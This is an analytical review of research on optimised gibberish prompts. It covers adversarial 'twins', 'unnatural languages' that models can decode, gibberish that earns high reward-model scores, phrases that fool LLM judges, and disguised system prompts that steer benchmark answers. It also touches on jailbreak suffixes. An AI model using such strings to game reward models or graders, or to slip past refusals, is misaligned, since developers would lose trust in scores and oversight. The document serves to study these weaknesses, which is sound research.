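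The amount of padding in the gibberish varied between models. At least one token could be deleted from 86% of the prompts for Pythia-12B, and from 60% for Pythia-1.4B and the two OLMo base models. For OLMo-7B-Instruct, the only model trained to follow instructions, this was true of just 27% of prompts, and on average only 0.4 of the ten tokens could be deleted. The evidence that much of the gibberish is padding is therefore weakest for the kind of model people chat with, though this result comes from one model and 104 prompts.

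Rakotonirina and colleagues call a token they couldn't delete a "keyword" if it has few possible replacements and a "filler" if it has many. The replacements for fillers are often digits, parts of words or common surnames. Tokens had 303 replacements on average, but half had 15 or fewer.

This helps explain why replacing tokens with the unknown-word marker did so much damage. The marker is only one substitute, and even for a typical filler, only a small share of the possible substitutes work. The two studies also use different tests. A swap can raise the divergence by shifting the probabilities of many replies without changing the model's most likely token at any step.

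Rakotonirina and colleagues checked how often a replacement changes the continuation in a sensible way, as when "Toronto" replaced "Phoenix". They looked at the cases where only one word of the continuation changed, which made up only about 3% of the total. The replacement token had a real but weak tendency to be closer in meaning to the new word than to the old one. This was true 59% of the time, compared with 48% for the token it replaced.

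The order of the tokens before the last one mattered, though they had expected those tokens to work as an unordered bag of keywords. When they shuffled all the tokens, the new continuation had an average similarity to the original of 0.03, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Keeping the last token in place raised this only to 0.06. Perhaps the earlier tokens form short chunks that shuffling breaks up. Of the neighbouring token pairs that occurred in Pythia's training data, about 60% were more common there in the order used by the gibberish than in reverse.

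To test whether people can see which tokens matter, the four researchers marked nearly 2,000 tokens as important or unimportant for the continuation. Tokens marked as important had a median of 2 working replacements. For the others, the paper gives a median of 15 in the text and 35 in a table. The higher figure is more plausible, because 15 is the median for all tokens together. On a small sample that all four labelled, they agreed unanimously 63% of the time, compared with 12.5% if each had tossed a coin.

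Experts who have already seen the continuation can pick out the important tokens fairly well. That is much easier than looking at `Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect` and predicting what a model will write. Only the ability to make such predictions would help someone checking prompts before they reach a model.

Most models split words into pieces, but that is probably not the main reason twins look strange. The small model that Melamed and colleagues trained on children's stories has a vocabulary of whole words, and its twins are no clearer. The twin of "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass" began "Bee Squeak Dickie paw Angeles Wee Table Bananas goat Jazz Tom". Removing "Tom" changed the model's behaviour less than removing "Bee" did, even though "Tom" looks like an obvious keyword.

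### Why the best prompt need not look natural

Real models are too complicated for anyone to check every prompt, so Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues (2026), in *Why Is Prompting Hard?*, studied predictors of coin flips. For these, they could try every prompt up to a given length and be certain which was best.

In one case, each training sequence comes from one of two coins, chosen with equal probability. One coin lands heads 20% of the time and the other 70%. The predictor's only evidence of which coin was chosen is the prompt of earlier flips. The natural prompt for making it predict like the 70% coin is a typical series of that coin's flips, about 70% heads, but the best prompt is all heads.

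To see why, let $w$ be the probability that an ideal predictor gives to the 70% coin after $h$ heads and $t$ tails. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{w}{1-w} = \left(\frac{0.7}{0.2}\right)^{h} \left(\frac{0.3}{0.8}\right)^{t}$$

Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 70% coin by 3.5, and each tail cuts them to three-eighths. A tail is always evidence for the wrong coin, even though the right coin produces plenty of them. For prompts of five flips, the formula gives:

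| Prompt | Probability of the 70% coin | Predicted chance of heads | Divergence for the next flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 heads | 99.8% | 69.9% | 0.000002 |
| 4 heads, 1 tail | 98.3% | 69.1% | 0.0002 |
| 3 heads, 2 tails | 85.8% | 62.9% | 0.011 |

The best prompt is the one that most strongly rules out the alternatives the predictor learned in training, and it can be quite different from a typical example of the task. Someone who knew about the task but not the 20% coin would have no reason to choose five heads.

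The effect is stranger for a coin that wasn't in the predictor's training data. Suppose we want the predictor to give the next flip a 60% chance of heads. No prompt of up to ten flips gets closer than five heads and five tails, which gives 59.8%. A prompt of six heads and four tails has the target share of heads, but it gives 68.7% because it makes the predictor assign nearly all its probability to the 70% coin, while five of each leaves more probability for other possibilities.

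Sometimes the best prompt does look natural. When Wenliang and colleagues trained predictors on coins with every possible bias equally common, the best prompts had about the right share of heads, provided the prompts and the sequences to predict were long enough. How odd the best prompt looks therefore depends on the training data, which outsiders usually can't see for a commercial language model.

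The coin example also shows why so many different prompts can work. The order of the flips makes no difference to the ideal predictor, and a few tails in a long run of heads barely change its prediction. Of the 1,024 possible prompts of ten flips, 176 bring the prediction for the 70% coin to within one percentage point of the target. With so many near-ties, which prompt scores best on a limited sample is partly luck. If the sample contains fewer heads than expected, a slightly weaker prompt will fit it better than the all-heads prompt. For a small transformer and prompts of up to ten flips, the best prompt often did not score highest even on large samples.

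Melamed and colleagues sampled only 100 replies for each instruction, so chance probably also affected which twin had the lowest loss. If thousands of strings are almost equally good, most of them will be unreadable because most strings are unreadable.

Wenliang and colleagues warn that these predictors are drastic simplifications of language models and leave out most of the effects of later training, including safety training. The coins explain why the best prompt can be unlike a typical example. But a row of heads is easy to read, so the coins don't explain why the best prompt would mix Russian, Hungarian and broken English.

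They also tried a similar experiment with real language models, using prompts that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote to make GPT-2 and Gemma 3 better at predicting positive or negative film reviews. All of these prompts were readable, but the best one for a given kind of review didn't always express the matching sentiment. The researchers rarely identified the best prompt when they compared the prompts on 250 reviews, and they needed about 1,700 reviews to identify it half the time.

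## Gibberish versions of texts that other models can read

A twin has to get the same replies as the original prompt, but Duan and colleagues only require that a model can translate the gibberish back into the original text. They call strings that pass this test "unnatural languages", and argue that these contain hidden features that many models can use. Their experiments show that models can get a lot of information out of very messy text. It is less clear how much of that information is hidden from people, because the strings still contain many of the original words.

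### Searching for a string that translates back

Let $S$ be the original text, $x$ a candidate string and $t$ a readable instruction, such as one to translate the text into natural language. The search looks for the string that makes the original text most likely, added up over several models $M$ and instructions:

$$\max_x \sum_{M} \sum_{t} \log p_M(S \mid x, t)$$

Duan and colleagues used a version of GCG with two models from 2023, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B. They started the search from the original text's words, shuffled and with exclamation marks inserted at random, rather than from placeholder tokens.

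One of the original texts was "The stock price of GoldMine Inc. increased by 20% last week." This is the middle of its gibberish version:

`The\\,\\stock baaelkrie@nuier priceungeureau got sich last '#GM;;heidisation Inc. weekestig %}20% durch`

Fragments of computer code appear on either side, and "GoldMine" appears near the end. A patient reader could probably guess most of the sentence. The words "increased" and "by" are missing, although "durch" can mean "by" in German.

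When the researchers had the strings translated back, 56% of the translations of short factual statements matched the original exactly, and a separate model judged that 86% kept the meaning. For arithmetic problems, the figures were 66% and 65%. An exact copy always keeps the meaning, so the second figure should be at least as high as the first, and the model's judgements must be a little unreliable. These results mostly show that the search worked, since it was designed to find strings that translate back to the original.

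### Questions about gibberish texts

Duan and colleagues also tested whether models can use the strings for something else. They put a gibberish text in front of a question in plain English, using two sets of 100 texts.

For the first set, GPT-3.5 wrote short statements about fictional companies and people, so that models couldn't answer from memory. Each statement generally came with one question about what happened and one about who was involved. For example, "EcoGardens launched a new sustainable packaging initiative" was paired with questions about which initiative EcoGardens had launched and which company had launched it. An answer counted as correct if it contained the expected keywords.

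The second set consisted of fairly easy problems from GSM8K, a collection of school maths questions. One begins "Carly collected 7 starfish with 5 arms each and one seastar with 14 arms." To find the total number of arms, a model has to match the 5 to the starfish and the 14 to the seastar, which gives 7 × 5 + 14 = 49. A model that finds all three numbers but swaps the 5 and the 14 might calculate 7 × 14 + 5 = 103.

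As a control, the researchers used the shuffled words with exclamation marks from which the search starts. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Facts: plain | Facts: shuffled | Facts: gibberish | Arithmetic: plain | Arithmetic: shuffled | Arithmetic: gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (used in search) | 89 | 55 | 93 | 85 | 20 | 42 |
| Vicuna-7B (used in search) | 96 | 40 | 86 | 63 | 12 | 20 |
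| Llama-3-8B | 99 | 29 | 63 | 58 | 18 | 50 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98 | 35 | 65 | 97 | 21 | 41 |
| Llama-3-70B | 97 | 73 | 93 | 100 | 38 | 75 |
| GPT-3.5 | 98 | 73 | 93 | 91 | 32 | 53 |
| GPT-4o | 98 | 61 | 88 | 95 | 25 | 53 |
| Average of the last five | 98 | 54 | 80 | 88 | 27 | 54 |

Every model did better with the gibberish than with the shuffled text. The five models that played no part in the search kept about 82% of their plain-text accuracy on the facts and 61.6% on the arithmetic. (NUS Computing's *How AI Models Learn to Read* (2025), an article from the Singapore university where the project was based, gives 61.6% as the accuracy itself, which was really 54%.)

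The factual questions are fairly easy because a question can contain most of the statement it tests. For example, to answer which company launched a sustainable packaging initiative, a model only has to find a company name in the gibberish. A model that found every name but missed everything else would score about 50%, close to the shuffled-text average of 54%. But Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B scored well below 50% on shuffled text, so they must have missed many of the names too. Duan and colleagues don't report results by type of question.

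The arithmetic results are better evidence, since the search doubled average accuracy, from 27% on shuffled text to 54% on gibberish. The scores for individual models are less reliable. Putting the text and the question in separate messages raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy on plain text from 58% to 77% but lowered it on gibberish from 50% to 40%. Its accuracy on gibberish therefore went from 86% of its plain-text accuracy to 52%. With only 100 problems, chance alone could easily move a score by five points. The averages changed much less, to 33% for shuffled text and 51% for gibberish.

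The ability to read these strings doesn't depend on chat training. The researchers also tested versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B without that training, first showing them eight solved problems in plain English. These models solved 38% and 42% of the gibberish problems, about half as many as they solved in plain text.

### Training on gibberish instructions

Duan and colleagues also tested whether models could learn from gibberish. They took LIMA, a set of about 1,000 instructions with carefully written answers, and replaced each shortened instruction with a gibberish version. The answers stayed in plain English. They then fine-tuned three models on these pairs and compared them with the same models fine-tuned on the plain instructions.

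The first comparison used AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a judge, here GPT-4o, reads two models' answers to the same plain instruction and picks the better one. A win rate of 50% means the models are equally good. The models trained on gibberish won about half the time: 49.78% for Llama-3-8B, 47.13% for Gemma-2-9B and 52.22% for Llama-3-70B. These average 49.71%, the figure in the paper's abstract, but the body gives an average of 48.82% without explaining the difference.

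But near-parity doesn't show that the models understood the gibberish, because a model can learn a great deal from the answers alone. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the LIMA answers with every instruction left blank. This model won 43.3% of comparisons with a normally trained one, while the model without fine-tuning won 2.4%. Even fine-tuning only on poems and the requests for them raised the win rate to 22.9%.

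Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the original model can already tell which answer fits an instruction, and mainly needs to learn to produce answers at all. Before fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B gave an instruction's own answer a higher probability than another instruction's answer about 80% of the time. In *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024), models trained on answers alone could also follow instructions. So training without instructions may fall only about seven points short of parity on AlpacaEval, although Hewitt and colleagues used different models.

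Duan and colleagues ran this control themselves, along with one that replaced each instruction with random tokens. They report that gibberish beat both by a large margin on AlpacaEval, but show the controls' win rates only in a chart. They give exact figures for MixEval, a mixture of questions from existing tests:

| Instructions used in training | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
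| Plain | 55.7% | 60.5% | 76.0% |
| Gibberish | 54.7% | 60.5% | 74.8% |
| None | 51.6% | 58.2% | 63.1% |
| Random tokens | 49.9% | 52.6% | 62.7% |

Leaving out the instructions lowered the two smaller models' scores by only about four and two points, so gibberish had little room to help. On the multiple-choice questions, Llama-3-8B did best when trained with no instructions, scoring 57.9% compared with 54.5% for plain instructions and 55.2% for gibberish. The clearest evidence comes from Llama-3-70B, which lost 13 points without instructions and regained nearly 12 of them with gibberish instructions.

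Random tokens gave the lowest overall score for all three models, perhaps because models learn from them that the instruction is unrelated to the answer. The gibberish instructions didn't have this effect, so the models probably got some information from them.

In another test, the researchers fine-tuned four models on gibberish versions of 1,333 GSM8K problems and tested them on 654 new gibberish problems. Average accuracy was 31.8%, compared with 20.6% after training on the plain versions, 14.5% with the problems left blank and 11.9% with random tokens. Duan and colleagues take this as evidence that gibberish has patterns of its own that models can learn. But training on messy text may just make models better at handling messy text in general. Training on shuffled problems would help to separate these explanations, but they don't report trying it. They also say that training on gibberish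 maths problems generally worked less well than training on plain ones, possibly because the problems are too long for the search.

### Keywords and the question that follows

Duan and colleagues think that models ignore the noise, pick out keywords, and work out how the keywords fit together from the question that follows. To find out which tokens a model relies on, they deleted them one at a time. Let $h(x)$ be the model's final-layer state at the last position of a string $x$, from which it predicts the next token. The importance of token $x_i$ is the distance that this state moves when the token is missing:

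$$I(x_i) = \lVert h(x) - h(x \text{ without } x_i) \rVert_2$$

They applied this to the gibberish arithmetic problems with Llama-3-8B. Tokens from the original text were more likely than the others to have an importance above 0.2 and tended to rank higher within each string. Most of the remaining tokens had low importance. But the measure is only a rough guide to which tokens the model needs, because a token can affect the next word without helping the model answer a question later.

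The question asked about a gibberish text may help a model interpret it. One example is the text "Brandon sold 86 geckos last year. He sold twice that many the year before." Duan and colleagues list the keywords in its gibberish version, with the noise removed, as "twice geckos year before last sold Brandon He". NUS Computing gives the question "How many geckos did Brandon sell the year before?" as an example of how a model could work out how these words relate. The question links Brandon to the geckos and to the earlier year, so a model that also recovers the number 86 only has to double it.

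To test this idea, the researchers compared a model's internal states on the gibberish and on the original text, each followed by the same question. The states became more similar as the model read the question, particularly at the words most closely related to the text. But the two inputs end with identical words, so their states would probably become more similar even if the model had extracted no meaning from the gibberish. The paper has no control that puts an unrelated text before the same question, which would show how much of the effect comes from the shared words.

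The researchers also converted some of the model's intermediate states back into words. For the geckos, "sold Brandon He" became "brandon He sold", which is closer to the original order. Their other example is less convincing because "Ruiz receives" was already in the right order in the gibberish. They then trained a simple probe to recover grammatical structure from a model's internal states. For a gibberish version of the EcoGardens sentence, they highlight one sensible part of the resulting diagram, but one hand-picked example isn't much evidence.

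The keyword account doesn't explain why the gibberish does better than shuffled text. The shuffled control contains every word of the original, has only exclamation marks as noise, and is followed by the same question. If models just ignored noise and reordered keywords, they should do at least as well on the shuffled text as on the gibberish. They did much worse, so the search must add useful information, perhaps by putting words in a better order or by adding tokens that show how they are related. Some of the apparent noise is probably not noise, which fits the finding of Rakotonirina and colleagues that many meaningless-looking tokens can't be deleted.

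### A hidden language or tolerance of noise

Duan and colleagues acknowledge that their strings inevitably contain tokens from the original and are therefore not fully unnatural. When they started without the original words and excluded those words' tokens from the search, they report that the results were much worse, but they give no figures. This experiment is the most informative one about a hidden language, and its failure suggests that the original words carry much of the information.

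It doesn't prove that the original words are necessary, however. A French translation of an English sentence would share few tokens with it, and most of these models could easily translate it back. Strings without the original words therefore exist, but the search was bad at finding them.

The five models that weren't used in the search solved 27% of the arithmetic problems from shuffled words, 54% from gibberish and 88% from plain text. By this rough calculation, a hidden language could account for at most the 27-point gain from shuffled words to gibberish. Some of that gain may come from a better word order or from foreign words like "durch", both of which people could use too. The researchers could have measured the effect of word order by searching for the best order of the original words without adding new ones.

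Another control kept only the most influential 30%, 50% or 70% of the original tokens, sometimes with random tokens added. None of the four models tested scored above 28% on any of these versions, while they scored between 41% and 75% on the gibberish. But the shortened texts often seem to have lost facts needed for the answer. In the starfish example, even the longest one is "Carly collected7 starfish5 arms each and one seastar arms." It omits the number 14, which is needed to solve the problem. The gibberish version contains all three numbers, so this comparison provides little evidence about how well models cope with noise.

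Models can also read badly damaged text that nobody has optimised for them. In *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) scrambled the letters within every word of recent news sentences, turning "Jon Rahm won the 2023 Masters" into "oJn amRh wno het 2023 Meatsrs", for example. Scrambling breaks most words into quite different tokens, but GPT-4 could undo about 95% of the damage, measured by the number of letter edits needed to restore the original.

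The researchers also tested how well models could answer questions about the scrambled text. To allow for lucky guesses, they measured accuracy again with the letters replaced by random ones, and calculated

$$\frac{A_{\text{scrambled}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

where each $A$ is the accuracy on one version of the text. A score of 100% means that scrambling did no harm, and 0% means that the scrambled text was no more useful than random letters. GPT-4 scored 87.8%, and the other models did considerably worse. On a set of maths problems with the numbers left intact, scrambling lowered GPT-4's accuracy only from 66.9% to 64.2%, but GPT-3.5's fell from 52.8% to 29.9%.

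These results show that a capable model can read text whose tokens differ greatly from the original's, even when the text was made without searching for a secret code. Cao and colleagues kept the words in order, unlike Duan and colleagues, and word order clearly matters for arithmetic. Still, tolerance of noise seems likely to explain more of the gibberish results than a hidden language. The models in both studies are now old, and newer ones may be able to read even more heavily damaged text.

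### Where "not bugs but features" comes from

The title of the paper by Duan and colleagues echoes one about images. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that image classifiers are easy to fool because they use real patterns that people can't see. They define a feature as a function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number. For a task with two labels, written as $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

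$$\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] \geq \rho > 0$$

It is also robust if it still tends to agree after the worst small change $\delta$ that the rules allow:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta} y f(x + \delta)\Big] \geq \gamma > 0$$

Suppose a faint texture appears in 90% of dog photos and 10% of cat photos. If $y$ is 1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and $f$ is 1 when the texture is present and −1 when it isn't, the average of $y f(x)$ is 0.8, so the texture is a useful feature. If an invisible change can add or remove the texture in any photo, the worst-case value of $y f(x)$ is always −1, so the feature isn't robust. Training a classifier only for accuracy doesn't penalize it for relying on the texture.

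To test whether such features exist in real photos, Ilyas and colleagues made small changes to training images so that a standard classifier gave each one a randomly chosen label, and relabelled the images to match. A person would see, for example, an ordinary picture of a dog with the label "cat". They trained a new classifier on these images alone and tested it on unaltered photos with correct labels. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten categories, it got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and about 10% for guessing.

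In a harder version, a fixed rule determined the new label, so that the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The classifier still labeled 43.7% of ordinary photos correctly. It could only have learned this from the small changes, so they must contain patterns that also help to classify ordinary photos.

This would also explain why adversarial images often fool more than one model. Models trained on similar photos learn similar fragile features, so a change that exploits those features in one model can also fool another. Among five types of network, the ones that learned more from the relabelled images were also easier to fool with adversarial images made for the original classifier.

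Ilyas and colleagues don't claim that every adversarial image works this way. They cite Nakkiran, who built adversarial images from which a new classifier learns nothing useful, so some adversarial images may be bugs. The debate about images has continued, for example in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025).

Like the altered images, the gibberish strings work on models that weren't used to find them, and models can learn from them. But the visible words in the gibberish point to the right answer, whereas the image experiment made the visible content useless or misleading, so the new classifier had to rely on what people can't see. A closer equivalent would be a string whose readable words suggest one meaning to people but which models reliably interpret differently.

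The training tests also differ, because Ilyas and colleagues' new classifier had to learn the categories from the altered images, while the language models could already match answers to instructions before Duan and colleagues fine-tuned them. The invisible image features also occur in ordinary photos, where they help a classifier, but nobody has shown that the odd tokens in the gibberish reflect patterns that help a model with ordinary text.

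Even for images, there is no sharp line between what people can and can't perceive. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical discussion of this research, describes an experiment in which people guessed the labels that computers would give to adversarial images. They did well above chance on most of the images. Similarly, many people could probably work out that the GoldMine string is about a stock price and 20%.

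The word "feature" can also make the phrase sound too reassuring. In Ilyas and colleagues' sense, a feature is a pattern that helps with prediction, and an attacker may still be able to exploit it. Duan and colleagues begin their paper with jailbreak prompts, but each of their own strings encodes a known, harmless text. A suffix that defeats a refusal doesn't have to encode anything, because the search for it scores only the opening of the reply. Suffixes do show some sign of shared structure. According to *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), suffixes found on different models activate overlapping sets of internal features, with an average overlap of 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.09 between suffixes and random text.

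Duan and colleagues also didn't test gibberish versions of requests that models normally refuse, so their question-answering results don't show whether a model that recovers a harmful meaning would comply or refuse.

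## Gibberish aimed at reward models, benchmark scores and tool use

Gibberish can cause trouble even when it isn't used to overcome a chatbot's refusal. Developers train chatbots to raise automatic scores, which is risky if nonsense can score highly. They also connect chatbots to email and the web, where a garbled string could trigger an action the user never asked for.

### Reward models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback needs far more ratings than people can supply. Developers therefore collect a limited number of human judgements and train a reward model to predict them. A reward model reads a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$ and returns one number, $R(x, y)$, which should be higher for better replies. Usually, people compare two replies to the same prompt, and the developers train the model so that

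$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(x, y_1) - R(x, y_2))}}$$

A gap of 2 points, for example, means an 88% chance that people would prefer the higher-scoring reply. The developers then train the chatbot to write replies with high scores.

*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether nonsense could get high scores too. Its main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an open reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public test of such models.

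Instead of using GCG, Zhang and colleagues trained a second language model to write the gibberish, with the scores as its only feedback. A language model normally writes fluent text, so on its own it would hardly ever try gibberish. They therefore used a fixed table to convert each token the attack model writes into another token, and the reward model sees only the converted text. A normal sentence becomes gibberish after conversion, and the attack model can learn by trial and error which tokens to write to get a high score.

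They made the table in two ways. When the attack model shared the reward model's vocabulary, they shuffled the vocabulary at random. When the vocabularies differed, they kept the token numbers unchanged. This also scrambles the reply, because token 5,000 stands for different text in the two vocabularies.

At each training step, the attack model writes eight replies to a prompt. Each reply $i$ gets an advantage, which compares its score $R_i$ with those of the whole group:

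$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If four replies scored −20, −18, −18 and −16, their advantages would be −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4, so the last one would become more likely even though −16 is a very low score. The search can therefore improve even when it starts with very low scores. With the shuffled vocabulary, the average score before training was −18.15, and only about 1% of replies outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

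The training prompts came from a set of 10,000 taken from real conversations. Zhang and colleagues then tested the attack model on 100 new prompts, with eight replies to each, and repeated the experiment on a second reward model built on Qwen:

| Text scored | Llama reward model: average score | Llama: share above GPT-5 | Qwen reward model: average score | Qwen: share above GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
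| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | – | 8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1% |
| Gibberish, token numbers kept | 33.64 | 97.6% | 16.86 | 97.9% |
| Gibberish, vocabulary shuffled | 43.78 | 100% | 14.81 | 92.9% |

One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. GPT-5's story scored 30.63 on the Llama reward model. A reply that repeated programming terms such as "Enumeration" and "BrowserAnimationModule", mixed with scraps of several languages, scored 43.75. On average, the shuffled gibberish scored 26 points above GPT-5's answers. By the formula above, that gap would mean odds of over 200 billion to one that people prefer the gibberish.

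The gibberish here is an input that the reward model scores wrongly. It isn't working as an instruction, because a reward model only returns a number. The reward models give random tokens low scores, so they don't favour unfamiliar text in general, unlike the digit classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues fooled with pure noise. The gibberish is more like the pictures that Nguyen and colleagues evolved, which also took a search to find. It is also very different from a sensible reply, so we can infer little from the result about small edits.

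It's unclear which part of the gibberish produces the high score. For the version with unchanged token numbers, Zhang and colleagues cut the replies short at intervals of 256 tokens and scored what was left. The average score was about 7 at 1,792 tokens, well below GPT-5's average, and above 30 at the full 2,048. They suggest the score depends on length. But cutting a reply short also removes its ending, and reward models usually compute the score at the last token, so the ending may matter more than the length. Deleting 256 tokens from the middle instead would help separate the two effects.

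### Training against a score that gibberish can fool

A high score is poor evidence that a reply is good when the reply came from a search for high scores. A developer who automatically kept the highest-scoring replies would nearly always choose this gibberish over GPT-5's answers.

Ordinary chatbot training probably wouldn't arrive at such gibberish, however. Developers usually subtract a penalty when the model being trained, $\pi$, moves away from the original model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. In a common form, training tries to raise

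$$R(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Suppose the trained model is certain to write a particular 2,048-token reply, and the original model gave each of its tokens a 1-in-1,000 chance. The logarithm of the ratio of the two models' probabilities for that reply is then about 14,000. With $\beta = 0.01$, the penalty is about 141 points, far more than the 26 points gained. The penalty would be smaller for repetitive gibberish, because repeated text is easier to predict. Zhang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0, which removed the penalty for their attack model.

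A chatbot also starts training with readable replies, which already score fairly well. To reach the high-scoring gibberish, it would probably first have to produce gibberish that scores badly, and training would move it back toward readable replies. The conversion table avoids this problem by making every reply gibberish from the start.

Readable replies that score too highly seem a more likely problem in practice than gibberish. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, also trained an attack model by reinforcement learning, but they trained it to find poor replies that one reward model scores highly and others don't. These replies remain natural language, so a chatbot in training could more easily happen to produce similar ones.

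Zhang and colleagues suggest adding their gibberish to the training data of future reward models. It would be easy to tell whether this had worked. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) points out that a scoring model fails in clearly defined ways, such as scoring a rejected reply above a better one, while a chatbot can go wrong in endless ways. But a new search after retraining might find new gibberish, as Nguyen and colleagues found with their fooling images.

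Language models that grade benchmark answers can have the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues cite studies in which a short phrase such as "Solution", or even a single colon, led such judges to give high scores regardless of the answer's quality. They also cite Zheng and colleagues, who designed gibberish by hand to disrupt a judge's template, which let a trivial model score highly.

### Irrelevant and garbled system prompts

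A strange prompt can also raise a benchmark score by changing the model's answers, even when the grading is sound. Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, searched for system prompts that seem unrelated to a benchmark's questions but improve the model's answers. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions a developer puts before the user's question.

Another language model, Qwen3.5-27B, writes the candidates. The researchers tell it to avoid the subject of the questions, and they suggest themes such as secret archives, rituals and keepers of lamps. A filter then rejects any candidate that contains a forbidden word, such as "equation" for maths questions. The prompts that pass still tell the model to answer the question directly and in a set format.

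The search starts with 24 candidates. A program tries them on training questions, keeps the best five, and has Qwen3.5-27B write 24 variations on those. Three rounds of variations bring the total to 96 candidates. Qwen3.5-27B gets the best prompts so far as examples but isn't trained during the search, unlike the attack model of Zhang and colleagues.

With so many candidates, one could easily get the highest score by luck. If all 96 had a true accuracy of 50% and the program tried each on 100 questions, the best would score about 62%. To guard against this, Batorski and colleagues use mostly new questions in each round, choose the winner on a separate validation set, and measure its accuracy on test questions not used in the search. They also average over three runs.

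They tested four models on seven benchmarks, which cover maths, medicine, science, general knowledge and murder mysteries. These are the average accuracies:

| Model | Best of seven generic prompts | PromptWizard | Irrelevant prompt for each benchmark | One irrelevant prompt for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 43.8% | 39.6% | 42.7% | 41.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 37.9% | 34.1% | 37.7% | 34.3% |
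| OLMo-3-7B | 49.4% | 58.1% | 57.8% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 60.1% | 68.0% | 73.2% | 73.3% |

The generic prompts are standard requests, such as to think step by step. PromptWizard is a program that tunes a prompt for a benchmark, and its prompts, unlike the irrelevant ones, can mention the task. On the two smallest models, the irrelevant prompts did no better than the best generic prompt. They did much better on the two larger models, but the search that found them used questions with known answers, while the generic prompts were not tuned. PromptWizard is a fairer comparison because it also tunes its prompts, and the irrelevant prompts clearly beat its average on the largest model, by 5 points.

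Some of the gain may have little to do with reasoning. On GSM8K, the set of school maths problems from the last section, Qwen3.5-27B scored between 47% and 83% with the generic prompts and 92% with an irrelevant one. The 92% score shows that the model can solve most of these problems, so the prompt may mainly affect whether it gives a clear answer in the form the grader expects.

The transfer results fit this explanation. OLMo-3-7B scored 90% on GSM8K with prompts found for it on that benchmark, but 14% with prompts found on medical multiple-choice questions. Qwen3.5-0.8B scored 0.1% on GSM8K with the medical prompts. Those prompts probably asked for a single letter, while GSM8K answers are numbers. Batorski and colleagues conclude that the prompts are specific to a model and a benchmark, but a mismatch in answer format could account for much of the drop.

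The comparison also lacks an empty system prompt and an irrelevant one chosen without a search. Either would help show how much the strange content itself contributes. The choice of generator makes some difference. When a model with four billion parameters wrote the candidates, the largest model's score on GSM8K was only 79%.

### Hidden hints and real gibberish

Batorski and colleagues also searched for prompts that push a model towards particular answers. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, their prompts made Qwen3.5-27B pick option A 99.9% of the time. Other prompts made it answer wrongly 81% of the time, though it normally gets about 95% right. Random guessing among the four options would be wrong 75% of the time, so these prompts must have steered the model away from some correct answers.

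The prompts for these tests may be less irrelevant than their name suggests. The researchers told the generator to hint at option A with phrases such as "the initial path is the only path", and to steer towards wrong answers by, for example, suggesting that the straightforward choice is forbidden. The forbidden-word filter wouldn't catch a metaphor, and a model that picks up the hint is following a disguised instruction.

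The effect mostly disappeared where a hint was harder to write. A plain command to always give a prime number made Qwen3.5-27B do so on 66% of GSM8K problems, compared with 15% for the disguised prompts. All four models gave primes between 14% and 15.4% of the time with the disguised prompts. These rates are consistent with the prompts doing almost nothing and about one answer in seven being prime anyway, but the comparison doesn't include the rate without steering.

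For a test of actual gibberish, the researchers told the generator to make 65% to 90% of each prompt's tokens meaningless, with invented syllables, digits and punctuation. About 20 ordinary English words could remain, plus the rule for formatting the answer. The test used GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions:

| Model | Accuracy: best generic prompt | Accuracy: readable irrelevant prompt | Accuracy: gibberish | Option A: readable irrelevant prompt | Option A: gibberish |
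|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 36.7% | 32.2% | 29.3% | 68.2% | 63.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40.0% | 31.9% | 29.3% | 63.9% | 38.2% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 34.4% | 33.3% | 35.6% | 69.7% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1% | 54.4% | 55.2% | 99.7% | 56.7% |

(The generic scores here come from the main results. The paper's table on gibberish gives lower ones for Llama and OLMo, 28.9% and 25.6%, although it describes them as the best.)

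Batorski and colleagues conclude that a prompt's structure can change a model's behaviour broadly even when most of the text is meaningless, but that a specific outcome like "always pick A" needs readable language. The evidence for the first claim comes mainly from Qwen3.5-27B, because gibberish did little or no better than the best generic prompt on the other three models. Judging by the scores, the test set seems to have had only 90 questions, so a gap of a few points could easily be chance.

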